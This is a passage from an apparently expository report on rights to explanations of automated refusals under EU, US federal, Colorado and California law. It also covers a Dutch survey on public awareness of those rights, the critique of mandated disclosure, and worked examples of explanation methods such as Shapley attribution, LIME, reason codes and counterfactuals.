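
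A bank that did not want to answer would still have good arguments. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, but lawmakers postponed Section 1, which contains the rules for classifying them, so the bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. It could also point to the amended Article 111, which exempts unchanged systems already on the market. That would free the bank from Article 86 for as long as it kept its old system, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged.

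The applicant could reply that lawmakers would have listed Article 86 among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to postpone it, and that anyone can see that Annex III lists credit scoring. That argument seems fair for new systems, but the bank's position looks stronger for existing ones because Article 111 covers the whole Act and not just Chapter III.

The developer's duty to give deployers usable documentation has been postponed, so a deployer might have to explain a decision before the developer has to help it do so. A person who gets no answer would complain to a national market surveillance authority, but several member states had yet to appoint one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

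None of this changed the GDPR. The European Commission proposed separate changes to it in November 2025, which were still under negotiation when Parliament and the Council adopted the AI amendments in June 2026. The proposal would let organisations treat a solely automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also let them refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company facing a lawsuit from a rejected applicant might well call her request an abuse, although the Court of Justice has held that the main purpose of the information is to help people contest decisions.

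### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law is older, and its duty to give reasons applies whether the decision came from a loan officer, a points table or a neural network. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating, and Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

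Under ECOA, a lender must name the specific factors that actually affected its decision, even if they look odd to the applicant, such as the age of a car. Writing that the applicant missed the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. Louis learned little more than that about her own refusal, but ECOA covers credit, and she was applying for a flat.

Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, short standard phrases that each name one factor. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that two years at an address was too short or that three would have been enough. The applicant therefore learns roughly where the problem was, but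 not how large it was or what would fix it.

Lenders find it harder to pick out four accurate reasons for a decision when a model has hundreds of inputs. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, took the position that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders cannot simply tick the closest item on its sample form. For example, if a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

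It is unclear how much weight the circulars still carry. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and circulars never bound the courts. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and neither has an exception for complex models. ECOA also lets applicants sue for damages without waiting for the regulator to act.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord, employer or lender who turns someone down partly because of a report from a screening or credit agency must give that person a notice. It must name the agency and say that the person can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors. It must also say that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. This helps someone whose report wrongly lists another person's eviction, but not someone in Louis's position.

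### Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, extends the notices people receive after a refusal beyond credit. From 1 January 2027, it covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, though many insurers and health-care organisations can follow separate rules. The act applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. A landlord using such a system could not avoid the act by having an employee approve each result.

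The deployer has 30 days after a refusal, or an offer on markedly worse terms, to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and offer a simple way to ask for more information. Someone who asks can learn the system's name and version, who developed it, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has passed this on. The deployer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so.

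Colorado's new act does not require deployers to give the reasons for their decisions. The state's 2024 AI act would have made them disclose the principal reasons, but the new act replaced it before it took effect. Deployers will still need some of that information, because the people who review decisions must have access to the principal factors behind the system's output. The statute gives affected people no equivalent right. The attorney general must write rules clarifying what the disclosures contain, and those rules could perhaps give affected people some of this information.

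An affected person can also ask to have wrong personal data corrected. This covers facts, such as a mistaken eviction record, but not scores, predictions or opinions. The person can also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the available primary evidence and may not simply default to the system's output.

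If this law had applied to Louis, Metropolitan could not have told her that it did not accept appeals. A reviewer would have had to consider her 16 years of rent payments. She could also have asked which types of data SafeRent used and seen that her voucher was not among them. But Metropolitan might have argued that a review was not commercially reasonable because other tenants were waiting. The act sets no deadline for the review and does not require a landlord to hold the apartment in the meantime.

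If a deployer ignores its duties, the person cannot sue under the act but keeps existing rights, such as the right to sue for discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The attorney general held a hearing on the draft implementing rules on 26 October 2026 and has until 1 January to adopt them. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Tech and banking groups had similar complaints, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC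 and two allies asked for stronger rules. The attorney general's office kept the date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind the office. That should worry companies, but the promise itself may hurt affected people more, because a landlord who is merely careless about notices has little to fear in the first months.

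Litigation does not appear to have delayed the new act. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold as a result. But Mills also gave 1 January as the new act's start date, as did Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC* on 20 November.

### California

California's rules, issued by its privacy regulator, put more of the work on the affected person, who has to ask for an explanation. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care, but only if the system replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. The rules do not apply if a person makes the decision and understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has the power to change the result. This test is closer to the GDPR's "solely" standard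 than to Colorado's.

Zweifel-Keegan points out that many systems may also fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy law applies only to certain businesses. The law excludes public agencies, non-profits and most small firms. It also exempts much of the information that federal law already covers, including data in credit reports, so a Californian landlord who relied on a report like SafeRent's would probably be outside the rules.

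Where the rules do apply, they require a more informative explanation than Colorado does. The business must tell a person who asks why it used the system, how the system processed their data to produce its output, and how the business used that output to decide. It normally has 45 days to answer, can extend this to 90, and does not have to reveal trade secrets.

People also get a notice before the decision and can opt out of the automated process, but the business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Employers and schools also do not have to offer it for some tools that only assess a person's ability, provided the tools work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected job applicant may therefore be able to find out how the software assessed her but have no right to an appeal. She also cannot sue under these rules.

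### What each law gives a rejected applicant

The table compares what a person gets after a refusal under each law, assuming that the law covers the decision.

| Law | Correcting wrong data | Contesting the decision | Changing one's circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A copy of the data and a right to have errors put right | A human's intervention and a right to contest, if the decision was solely automated | Possibly an account of how different data would have changed the result |
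| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing beyond the GDPR | An explanation to base a challenge on, but no right to a review | Perhaps a hint, from the main elements of the decision |
| US federal credit law | A free credit report and a way to dispute errors, if a report played a part | Specific reasons and a right to sue the lender, but no right to a second look | The main factors, without amounts or thresholds |
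| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Correction of facts, but not of scores or predictions | Human review where commercially reasonable, but no right to sue under the act | The types of data used; the statute does not require reasons |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | A general right to correct personal data | An appeal to a human, if the business offers one in place of an opt-out | An account of how the system used the person's data, on request |

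## How many people know their rights, ask and complain

A law that gives people information on request helps only those who make the request. CK spent years going through a regulator and several courts after she was refused a €10 phone contract, so her case is a poor guide to what most people do. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority is better evidence. It was published on 21 April 2026, the same day as the authority's draft guidelines on explanations.

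### What Dutch residents know

The research firm Invior ran the survey for the authority. In April 2025 it sent an online questionnaire to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel, and 1,480 (15%) completed it. Invior weighted the answers by age and gender to match the adult population. In May it held three online focus groups with 21 residents in total. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing trade, reports the results in detail.

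Most respondents knew their general data rights, with 89% aware that they could ask what an organisation does with their data, 84% that it must tell them in advance what it intends to do and why, and 81% that they could have their data corrected or deleted. But 37% did not know that they could have a human intervene, the right that matters most after an automated refusal. Digital skills did not help much, since 40% of the most skilled group wrongly believed that they had no such right.

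Invior also included an invented right, "the right not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents took it for a real one. (This figure is separate from the 37% above.) Some people evidently tick whatever sounds plausible, so the other figures are probably too high. If people who don't know a right guess "yes" 37% of the time, then only about 41% of respondents knew about the right to human intervention, not 63%. That correction may be too large, because the invented right resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by computer. Someone who half remembered Article 22 could easily have ticked the false option.

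To use any of these rights, a person also has to suspect that a system was involved. Most respondents (76%) thought they encountered algorithms every day, but when Invior described particular situations and asked how likely it was that algorithms were behind them, the answers varied widely.

| Situation | Thought an algorithm probable or very probable |
|---|---|
| Adverts for party supplies follow a visit to party websites | 87% |
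| A web shop's chatbot processes personal data | 68% |
| Security cameras flag a shopper as a suspect | 50% |
| Several large companies reject the same job applicant | 39% |
| A long-standing applicant for social housing never gets a viewing, though peers do | 36% |

Respondents were best at spotting algorithms where the least was at stake. The housing example came from a real case, in which the applicant found the error only by requesting his data. Respondents who doubted that software was behind the job rejections were not necessarily wrong. A 2020 report by the Dutch human rights institute found that just over one in ten employers used algorithms to select and evaluate applicants. That doubt is becoming less reasonable, because the use of AI in recruitment is rising strongly, according to *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), a periodic report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens,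 the Dutch data protection authority.

Even people who suspect an algorithm was used may struggle to confirm it. Some Dutch municipalities use risk scores to choose which benefit claimants to investigate. Universiteit Leiden's *Informatierechten bij profilering*, a guide for those claimants, warns that it isn't always easy to find out whether a score played a part.

### From a bad decision to a complaint

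Invior asked respondents whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain why. About one in five said yes. They mentioned job rejections, blocked accounts, fines, refused loans, wrong decisions about benefits and trouble with debt collectors. The head counts below are approximate because they were calculated from the percentages.

| Answer | Share | People |
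|---|---|---|
| Had experienced an unexplained adverse decision | 19% of all respondents | 280 |
| Complained to the organisation | 44% of those 280 | 124 |
| Contacted the data protection authority | 5% of those 280 | 14 |
| Made no complaint | 39% of those 280 | 110 |

Of the people who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could and 27% did not know where or how. Another 20% did not think the matter serious enough, and 18% saw no point. People in the focus groups gave similar reasons, saying that they did not know where to start and doubted that anyone would believe them.

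The survey's margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points for the full sample, but nearer 6 points for the 280 people with a bad experience and 9 for the 110 who stayed silent. These margins allow only for chance, and bias in who answered is a bigger concern. Panel members had signed up to fill in questionnaires, and 85% of those invited did not complete this one. Those who did were probably more interested in algorithms and more comfortable online than the average resident, and weighting by age and gender cannot correct for that. The survey therefore probably overstates how many people know their rights. The direction of the error for bad experiences is harder to guess, since people with a grievance may have been keener to take part.

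The 19% comes from a question about unexplained decisions, whether made by a person or a program, and respondents often could not tell which. It therefore also does not measure how many people an algorithm has harmed. It would miss anyone who was given a plausible but false reason, and anyone who never learned that a decision had been made, like the housing applicant before he requested his data.

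Official counts offer a rough check on the survey. The authority received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, fewer than one for every thousand residents but 75% more than the year before (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year*). Most were about organisations that were not open about the data they held or refused to delete it. In the survey, about 1% of all respondents (5% of 19%) had contacted the authority about an unexplained decision. That would be some 140,000 Dutch adults, about ten times the 2025 total for all privacy subjects. The two figures can both be right, because the survey asked about people's whole lives and not one year, but they are easier to reconcile if complainers are over-represented on the panel.

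The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, writes in its priorities for 2026–2028 that violations of fundamental rights are increasingly invisible, and that complaints about them come too late or never. It adds that its compulsory work, much of it responding to what others send in, leaves too little capacity for its own investigations.

### Few appeals, many successes

In an earlier survey by the Dutch authority, most people knew their privacy rights but only 12% had ever used one, as the trade publication Computable (2019) reported. The others did not know how, found it too much trouble or did not think it important enough. *Enslaving the Algorithm*, a legal paper from 2018, noted that very few ordinary people make access requests and predicted that even fewer would use a right to an explanation.

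Data on American health insurance count actual appeals rather than relying on people's memories. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and that insurers upheld 56% of the decisions appealed, which implies they changed about 44%, according to MedCity News (2025). KFF has since studied prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to approve a treatment. *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (employercoverage, 2026) reports that in 2025 insurers on the public marketplaces for individual cover refused about 18% of standard requests on average, and reversed about 43% of the refusals that people appealed. Staff make many of these decisions without a machine-learning system, so the figures are evidence of how people respond to refusals, not of how accurate algorithms are.

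Insurers reverse nearly half of the denials that people appeal, but the share of all denials that are wrong may be lower, because the people who appeal may well have the best cases. Of every 1,000 denied claims, at most 10 lead to an appeal, and insurers reverse about four. Appeals of the other 990 would overturn another 436 if they succeeded at the same rate, but none if everyone with a good case had already appealed.

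The truth is probably somewhere in between. People have more reason to appeal when the bill is large or their doctor supports them. On the other hand, KFF found that only 40% of consumers thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and not knowing that has little to do with the strength of one's case. Even if the unappealed denials were only a tenth as likely to fall, about 44 of them would be reversible, ten times as many as the insurers now reverse. (Not every reversal means that the insurer made a mistake, since the patient may simply have sent in a missing document.)

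Lenders in the United States have sent applicants notices giving reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, yet there seem to be no comparable figures on how many applicants use them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites analysts who consider the notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly, but that judgment does not show how many people have managed to use one.

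### The argument that mandated disclosure fails

These low numbers are consistent with the argument of Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010). *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* argues that forcing organisations to inform people is a popular way to regulate that hardly ever works. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred such duties in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, then surveyed research on whether disclosures of this kind improve decisions, and found that they generally did not. In a summary of their book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

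Their explanation is that disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, organisations supply them properly, and people find, understand and use them, and each of these steps often fails. In one survey, fewer than 1% of patients knew the published rating of their hospital or surgeon. Financial privacy notices required the reading skills of a third- or fourth-year college student, in a country where more than 40 million adults were functionally illiterate. Rewriting the documents in plain language has limited benefit, because replacing technical words makes the text longer, and fewer people finish it.

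Ben-Shahar and Schneider's "trump card" is what they call the accumulation problem. They imagine a consumer named Chris who reads every disclosure he meets in a day, from the warning on his toaster's cord to the rules of his daughter's soccer league, and falls asleep over the papers for refinancing his house. Any one of these documents might be worth reading if Chris had nothing else to decide, but nobody could read them all and have time for the rest of life, so skipping them is sensible.

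They also think disclosure does harm, because it lets lawmakers appear to have solved a problem, which makes stronger rules less likely, and because it helps educated people more than the poor, who often face harder choices. They suggest that people mostly want advice rather than data, and that lawmakers should consider ratings, good default options and, in some cases, bans.

The argument has limits, and they acknowledge some of them. It applies only to standard, pre-packaged information. They accept that very simple disclosures can work, such as the Los Angeles restaurant grades, though they wrote before Ho and colleagues cast doubt on the grades' health benefits. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb (2015) agrees that people seldom study long documents before deciding, but points out that some disclosures are meant to work through quick impressions. Bubb rejects a general presumption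 against disclosure and would test which disclosures work.

### The moment after a refusal

Unlike most of what Chris reads, an explanation of a refusal is about his own case and comes only occasionally, and he has a reason to read it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) similarly argues that an explanation of an automated decision can help a person act even if the general public does not understand how algorithms work.

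American credit law relies on the same idea. Collazo's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2021) quotes a 1976 Senate report, according to which refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". Applicants also have 60 days from the refusal notice to check their credit report, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*.

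Chris receives one disclosure like this during his day. His car breaks down, and the repair shop calls to tell him what the parts and labour will cost. For once he understands the information and wants it. The price seems inflated, but he can't easily tow the car to another shop, so he agrees to pay. Mary Louis was in much the same position after she was refused, because she had good reason to object but nowhere to take her objection.

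The Dutch figures support the claim about motivation, since 44% of people who received an unexplained decision complained to the organisation, far more than would read a privacy policy. The insurance figures suggest the opposite. American insurers must give their reasons and describe the appeal process when they deny a claim, which should be a useful time to receive this information, yet people appeal fewer than 1% of denials.

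Much of the gap between 44% and 1% probably comes from the denominators. Invior counted people who remembered a bad decision, while KFF counted all denied claims, including small ones that the patient may barely have noticed. A formal appeal also takes more work than the complaints Invior counted, which may have required only a phone call. Neither figure shows whether explanations make people more likely to complain or to win. Testing that would require comparing similar people who did and did not receive a proper explanation, and the Dutch respondents were, by definition, all people who had not.

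Disclosure might also help people who never read it. The same Senate report argued that knowing they must explain their decisions will discourage creditors from discriminating. *Five policy uses* finds that this duty has made American lenders more cautious with algorithms and may have led them to prefer models that are easier to interpret. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also allow for this kind of effect, since they think the hygiene grades led some restaurants to clean up. The effect does not depend on applicants' reading skills, but it would do little for someone the lender has already refused by mistake.

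The reasons Dutch respondents gave for not complaining are the best argument for a much shorter disclosure. Assuming each person gave only one reason, 58% of those who stayed silent did not know that they could complain, or where or how to do it. A sentence in the refusal letter with an address and a deadline for complaints could have helped them. The 18% who saw no point in complaining would need some evidence that organisations change their decisions.

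## How an explanation is produced from a model

A refusal letter can only give reasons that somebody, or some program, has first worked out from the model. There are several ways to do this, and they can give the same applicant different answers. A small invented loan model is enough to show why. It has three inputs, with money in thousands of euros:

Score = 20 + income − 1.5 × debt + 2 × years at current address

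The lender approves everyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a recorded debt of 12 and one year at her address. She scores 20 + 30 − 18 + 2 = 34, so the lender refuses her.

This formula is short enough that the lender could send it to her, and she could check the arithmetic and try out any change she liked. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, make the general point that a simple model needs no explanation besides itself. When a model has hundreds of inputs, however, few people could follow the full calculation, and lenders tend to treat it as a trade secret. The applicant gets a summary instead, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

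### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. It does this by comparing the applicant with another applicant, because an income of 30 is neither good nor bad by itself. An average applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and five years at the address scores 58, which is 24 points more than the refused applicant.

| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Difference × weight | Points |
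|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −10 × 1 | −10 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −4 × 2 | −8 |
| Debt | 12 | 8 | 4 × −1.5 | −6 |
| Total | | | | −24 |

This is easy because the model is a plain sum, so the points for each input don't depend on the other inputs. Many machine-learning models don't work this way. Suppose the lender adds a rule that takes off another 6 points if an applicant has a debt above 10 and has lived at their address for less than two years. The refused applicant's score drops to 28, the average applicant's stays at 58, and the gap grows to 30. But the extra 6 points belong to debt and address jointly, since neither would trigger the rule alone.

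Shapley values are one way to divide them among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, and here the players are the inputs. The calculation starts with the average applicant, swaps in the refused applicant's values one at a time, and records how far the score falls at each swap. If debt goes in before address, debt lowers the score by 6 points and address by 14, because the rule only takes effect at the second swap. In the opposite order, address lowers it by 8 and debt by 12. The averages over all possible orders are 11 points for address, 10 for income and 9 for debt. They add up to 30, and address replaces income as the biggest factor.

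Lundberg and Lee built SHAP, a widely used attribution method, on this idea. They proved that among methods that express a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. The contributions add up exactly to the score, a missing input contributes nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input matters more. The proof doesn't determine whom to compare the applicant with or make the shares a good guide to action. For the extra rule, the method assigns 3 points each to debt and address, but the applicant could avoid all 6 by reducing her debt to 10 or waiting a year.

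Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Calculating them requires the model's score for 8 combinations of values when there are three inputs, but more than a billion when there are 30, so software usually estimates them. Nair, Feng and colleagues, all at the bank Wells Fargo, show in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that the exact calculation stays manageable if a lender uses a model in which only two or three inputs interact at a time.

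*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents a method called LIME. The software generates many variations of the applicant's data, runs each one through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting the variations closest to the applicant's data most heavily. The weights of that sum are the explanation. The original loan formula is already a weighted sum, so LIME could recover its weights of 1, −1.5 and 2.

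With the extra rule, the result depends on how far the variations may differ from the applicant, which somebody has to choose. If they are all very close to the applicant, they all receive the 6-point penalty, and the fitted weights don't reflect the rule. If they range more widely, some don't receive it, and the fit attributes the penalty partly to debt and partly to address. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be so nonlinear near a case that no simple sum describes it, though LIME can measure how well its own sum fits. Nair and colleagues think that methods of this kind are unsuitable for credit refusals when the refused applicant is far from anyone the lender would approve, because an approximation that is good near the refused applicant may be bad near an approved one.

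### From a ranking to reason codes

A lender can turn an attribution into reason codes by ranking the inputs by how many points each took off the applicant's score, then looking up a standard phrase for each of the top few. Under the original formula, the applicant's letter might list "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", then "length of residence", then a reason related to her debts.

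The order of the reasons for the same refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the American rules, a lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the people who just passed have an average income of 36, a debt of 10 and four and a half years at their address, which gives a score of exactly 50. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 7 points on time at address, 6 on income and 3 on debt. The main reason for her refusal is now her time at address.

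Nair and colleagues report another common method, in which lenders compare refused applicants with someone who has the best or nearly the best value on every input. They suggest that a median would be more reasonable. It is hard to know what any particular lender does. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note that it isn't even clear whether firms use the two methods in the official commentary.

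Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much an explanation depends on whom the applicant is compared with. They simulated credit records, trained a model on them and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the narrow passers whom the model treated most like that applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. When they kept the comparison fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, the leading reason changed for about 7%. Real credit files may behave differently, but in this simulation the choice of comparison changed the leading reason far more often than the model's errors did.

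One applicant, chosen because the change in the explanation was unusually large, had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with all applicants who narrowly passed, the late payment was the leading reason, and credit use did not count against the applicant at all. When the comparison was limited to similar applicants who narrowly passed, all of whom had also paid late at some point, credit use became the leading reason.

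The same applicant had a credit history of more than 24 years, yet in the first comparison the length of that history was the second-largest factor against them. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the risk formula so that a short history lowers the estimated risk for people who use much of their credit. A reason code such as "length of credit history" would be accurate, but almost anyone who received it would conclude that their history was too short.

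### The smallest change that reaches 50

A counterfactual explanation starts from the outcome the applicant wanted, and ideally gives the smallest change to her record that would have led to it. She is 16 points short, and there are many ways to find them:

- an income of 46 instead of 30
- a debt of about 1.3 instead of 12
- nine years at her address instead of one
- a debt of 6 together with an income of 37

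Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned the search for the smallest change into an optimisation problem in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real record, x′ is the altered record, f is the model and y′ is the score she needs, 50. The first part is a penalty for missing that score, and the software raises λ until the altered record's score is close enough to 50. The second part, d, is the distance between the two records. Software that trains a model by adjusting its weights to fixed data can also run this search, which adjusts the data and keeps the weights fixed.

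Defining d is difficult because someone has to decide how many euros count as the same distance as one year. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the median, and adding up the results. A change of €5,000 then counts as small if incomes in the lender's data vary a lot.

The table compares the four routes under three measures. The first treats €1,000 and one year as equal. The other two are for invented lenders with different customers. Lender A's typical spreads are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years at the address, while lender B's are 5, 5 and 2.

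| Route to a score of 50 | Raw units | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 46 | 16 | **1.6** | 3.2 |
| Debt 1.3 | 10.7 | 2.7 | **2.1** |
| Nine years at the address | **8** | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Debt 6 and income 37 | 13 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The smallest change (in bold) is different under each measure. With raw units, the "smallest" change is to stay put for another eight years. Lender A would tell her to earn more and lender B would tell her to pay off her debt, even though both use the same formula and pass mark.

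If the distances for each input are added together and the model is a plain sum, the shortest route always changes only the input that gains the most points per unit of distance. The combined route is therefore never chosen, though it might well suit her best. Changing one input keeps the message short, which is one reason Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell prefer this kind of measure. Squaring the raw differences before adding them would instead spread the change over all three inputs, giving an income of 32.2, a debt of 8.7 and 5.4 years at the address.

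They tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. For each student, they looked for changes to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. With squared raw distances, one student's grade average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4, and the exam score had to rise slightly. With the measure they recommend, the student's grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

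A better statistical scale solves only part of the problem. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in a job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, and that neither figure measures how hard the change is for the applicant. Someone expecting a pay rise and someone caring for a sick parent could get the same advice. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), most research has considered only one type of counterfactual, the closest input with a different outcome, although Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell themselves thought that several different ones would often help more.

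### What each format leaves out

| Format | What the refused applicant might read | What she would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reason codes | Income insufficient; length of residence; level of debt | The values on file, the points each one cost and the pass mark |
| Feature attribution | Income −10, address −8, debt −6, compared with an average applicant | Which changes would get her to 50 |
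| Counterfactual | With an income of 46, you would have got the loan | That paying off most of her debt would also have worked |

The reason codes do not show her that the lender has recorded a debt of 12, so she could not tell from the letter if that figure were wrong.

The attribution is more precise, but it could easily mislead her about what to do. Her income lowered her score the most, so she might try to raise it to the average of 40. She would then score 44 and get another refusal.

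The counterfactual gives her a target, and the Court of Justice has suggested that something close to it could satisfy the GDPR. But it describes only one set of changes that would alter the result, and can leave out factors she might want to object to. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for two Black students included changing their race to white, which shows that race affected their predictions. The counterfactuals for the white students, from the same model, did not include race. The absence of an input from a counterfactual is therefore not evidence that the input was irrelevant.

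Barocas and colleagues attribute these gaps to the different purposes of reason codes and counterfactuals. Reason codes are meant to show people what counted against them, and the most damaging factors may be ones they can't change. Counterfactuals are meant to help people succeed next time, so they focus on whatever is easiest to change, and people may not learn that the decision depended mostly on something they can't change.

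A lender could avoid much of this by combining the formats. For the loan model, the recorded values, the points, the pass mark and four ways to reach 50 would all fit on one page. They would not fit if the model had hundreds of inputs, and Barocas and colleagues note that a lender who keeps giving more explanations eventually reveals the model. Lenders therefore have to choose what to disclose, and some may choose in their own interest.

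### When a language model writes the reasons

All these methods were designed for models that turn a known set of inputs into a number or a category. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, can read a whole CV or application letter and return a score with a paragraph of reasons. That paragraph may be easier to read than any attribution. But the model generates it like all its text, one likely word after another, and nothing in this process guarantees that the reasons match what led to the score. Reasons generated after the score may only be a justification for it. If the reasons came first, they may have influenced the score, but so may other details in the application that the paragraph leaves out.

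The risk is smaller if the language model only reports on another model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes software agents that run various explanation methods and put the results into plain language for people with different levels of expertise. If such an agent told the refused applicant that her debt had lowered her score the most, anyone with the attribution could see the mistake, because debt lowered it by 6 points and income by 10. When the language model does the scoring itself, there is no separate calculation to check its reasons against.

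An organisation using a model can still run experiments on it. Suppose a language model scores a loan application at 34 and gives the applicant's level of debt as the reason. The lender can lower the debt in the text, change nothing else and run the application again. If the score stays the same, debt probably wasn't lowering it. The lender can also change something the reasons never mention, such as the applicant's name or district, and check whether the score changes. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the lender needs to run each version several times.

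LIME explains a model's output for a piece of text by removing words and recording how the output changes. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program, much simpler than a language model, that sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The program was right 94% of the time, but in the case they examined it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. A language model that relied on the same words could still write a sensible paragraph about theology.

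Experiments of this kind are good for checking a particular suspicion but worse at producing a complete list of reasons, because a CV contains so many details that could be changed. The applicant cannot run them without access to the system. In the EU, an employer or lender who forwards the paragraph without checking it may also breach the GDPR if the reasons are wrong.

### Explanation cards

People can draw unsupported conclusions even from a correct explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her bank account, whom a bank advises to increase her balance to $14,000. She might plan to save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. Neither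 assumption follows from the counterfactual, and either can be false when the model is complex.

They propose that whoever provides an explanation should work out such limits and print them on an explanation card. Their loan example uses a decision tree (a model that works like a flow chart) trained on old German credit records with amounts in Deutschmarks. The card first gives the decision and the counterfactual: the system refused the applicant because she has no savings, and she should open a savings account with 100 DM. It then adds three kinds of information.

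- The advice holds as long as her savings stay above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Other changes, such as a new job or more dependants, could alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

With a decision tree, the provider can read these limits directly off the branches. Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual is uninformative, in a precise mathematical sense, if any slight difference in the applicant or the suggested change makes it fail. The applicant cannot know whether her counterfactual has this problem unless the provider tells her.

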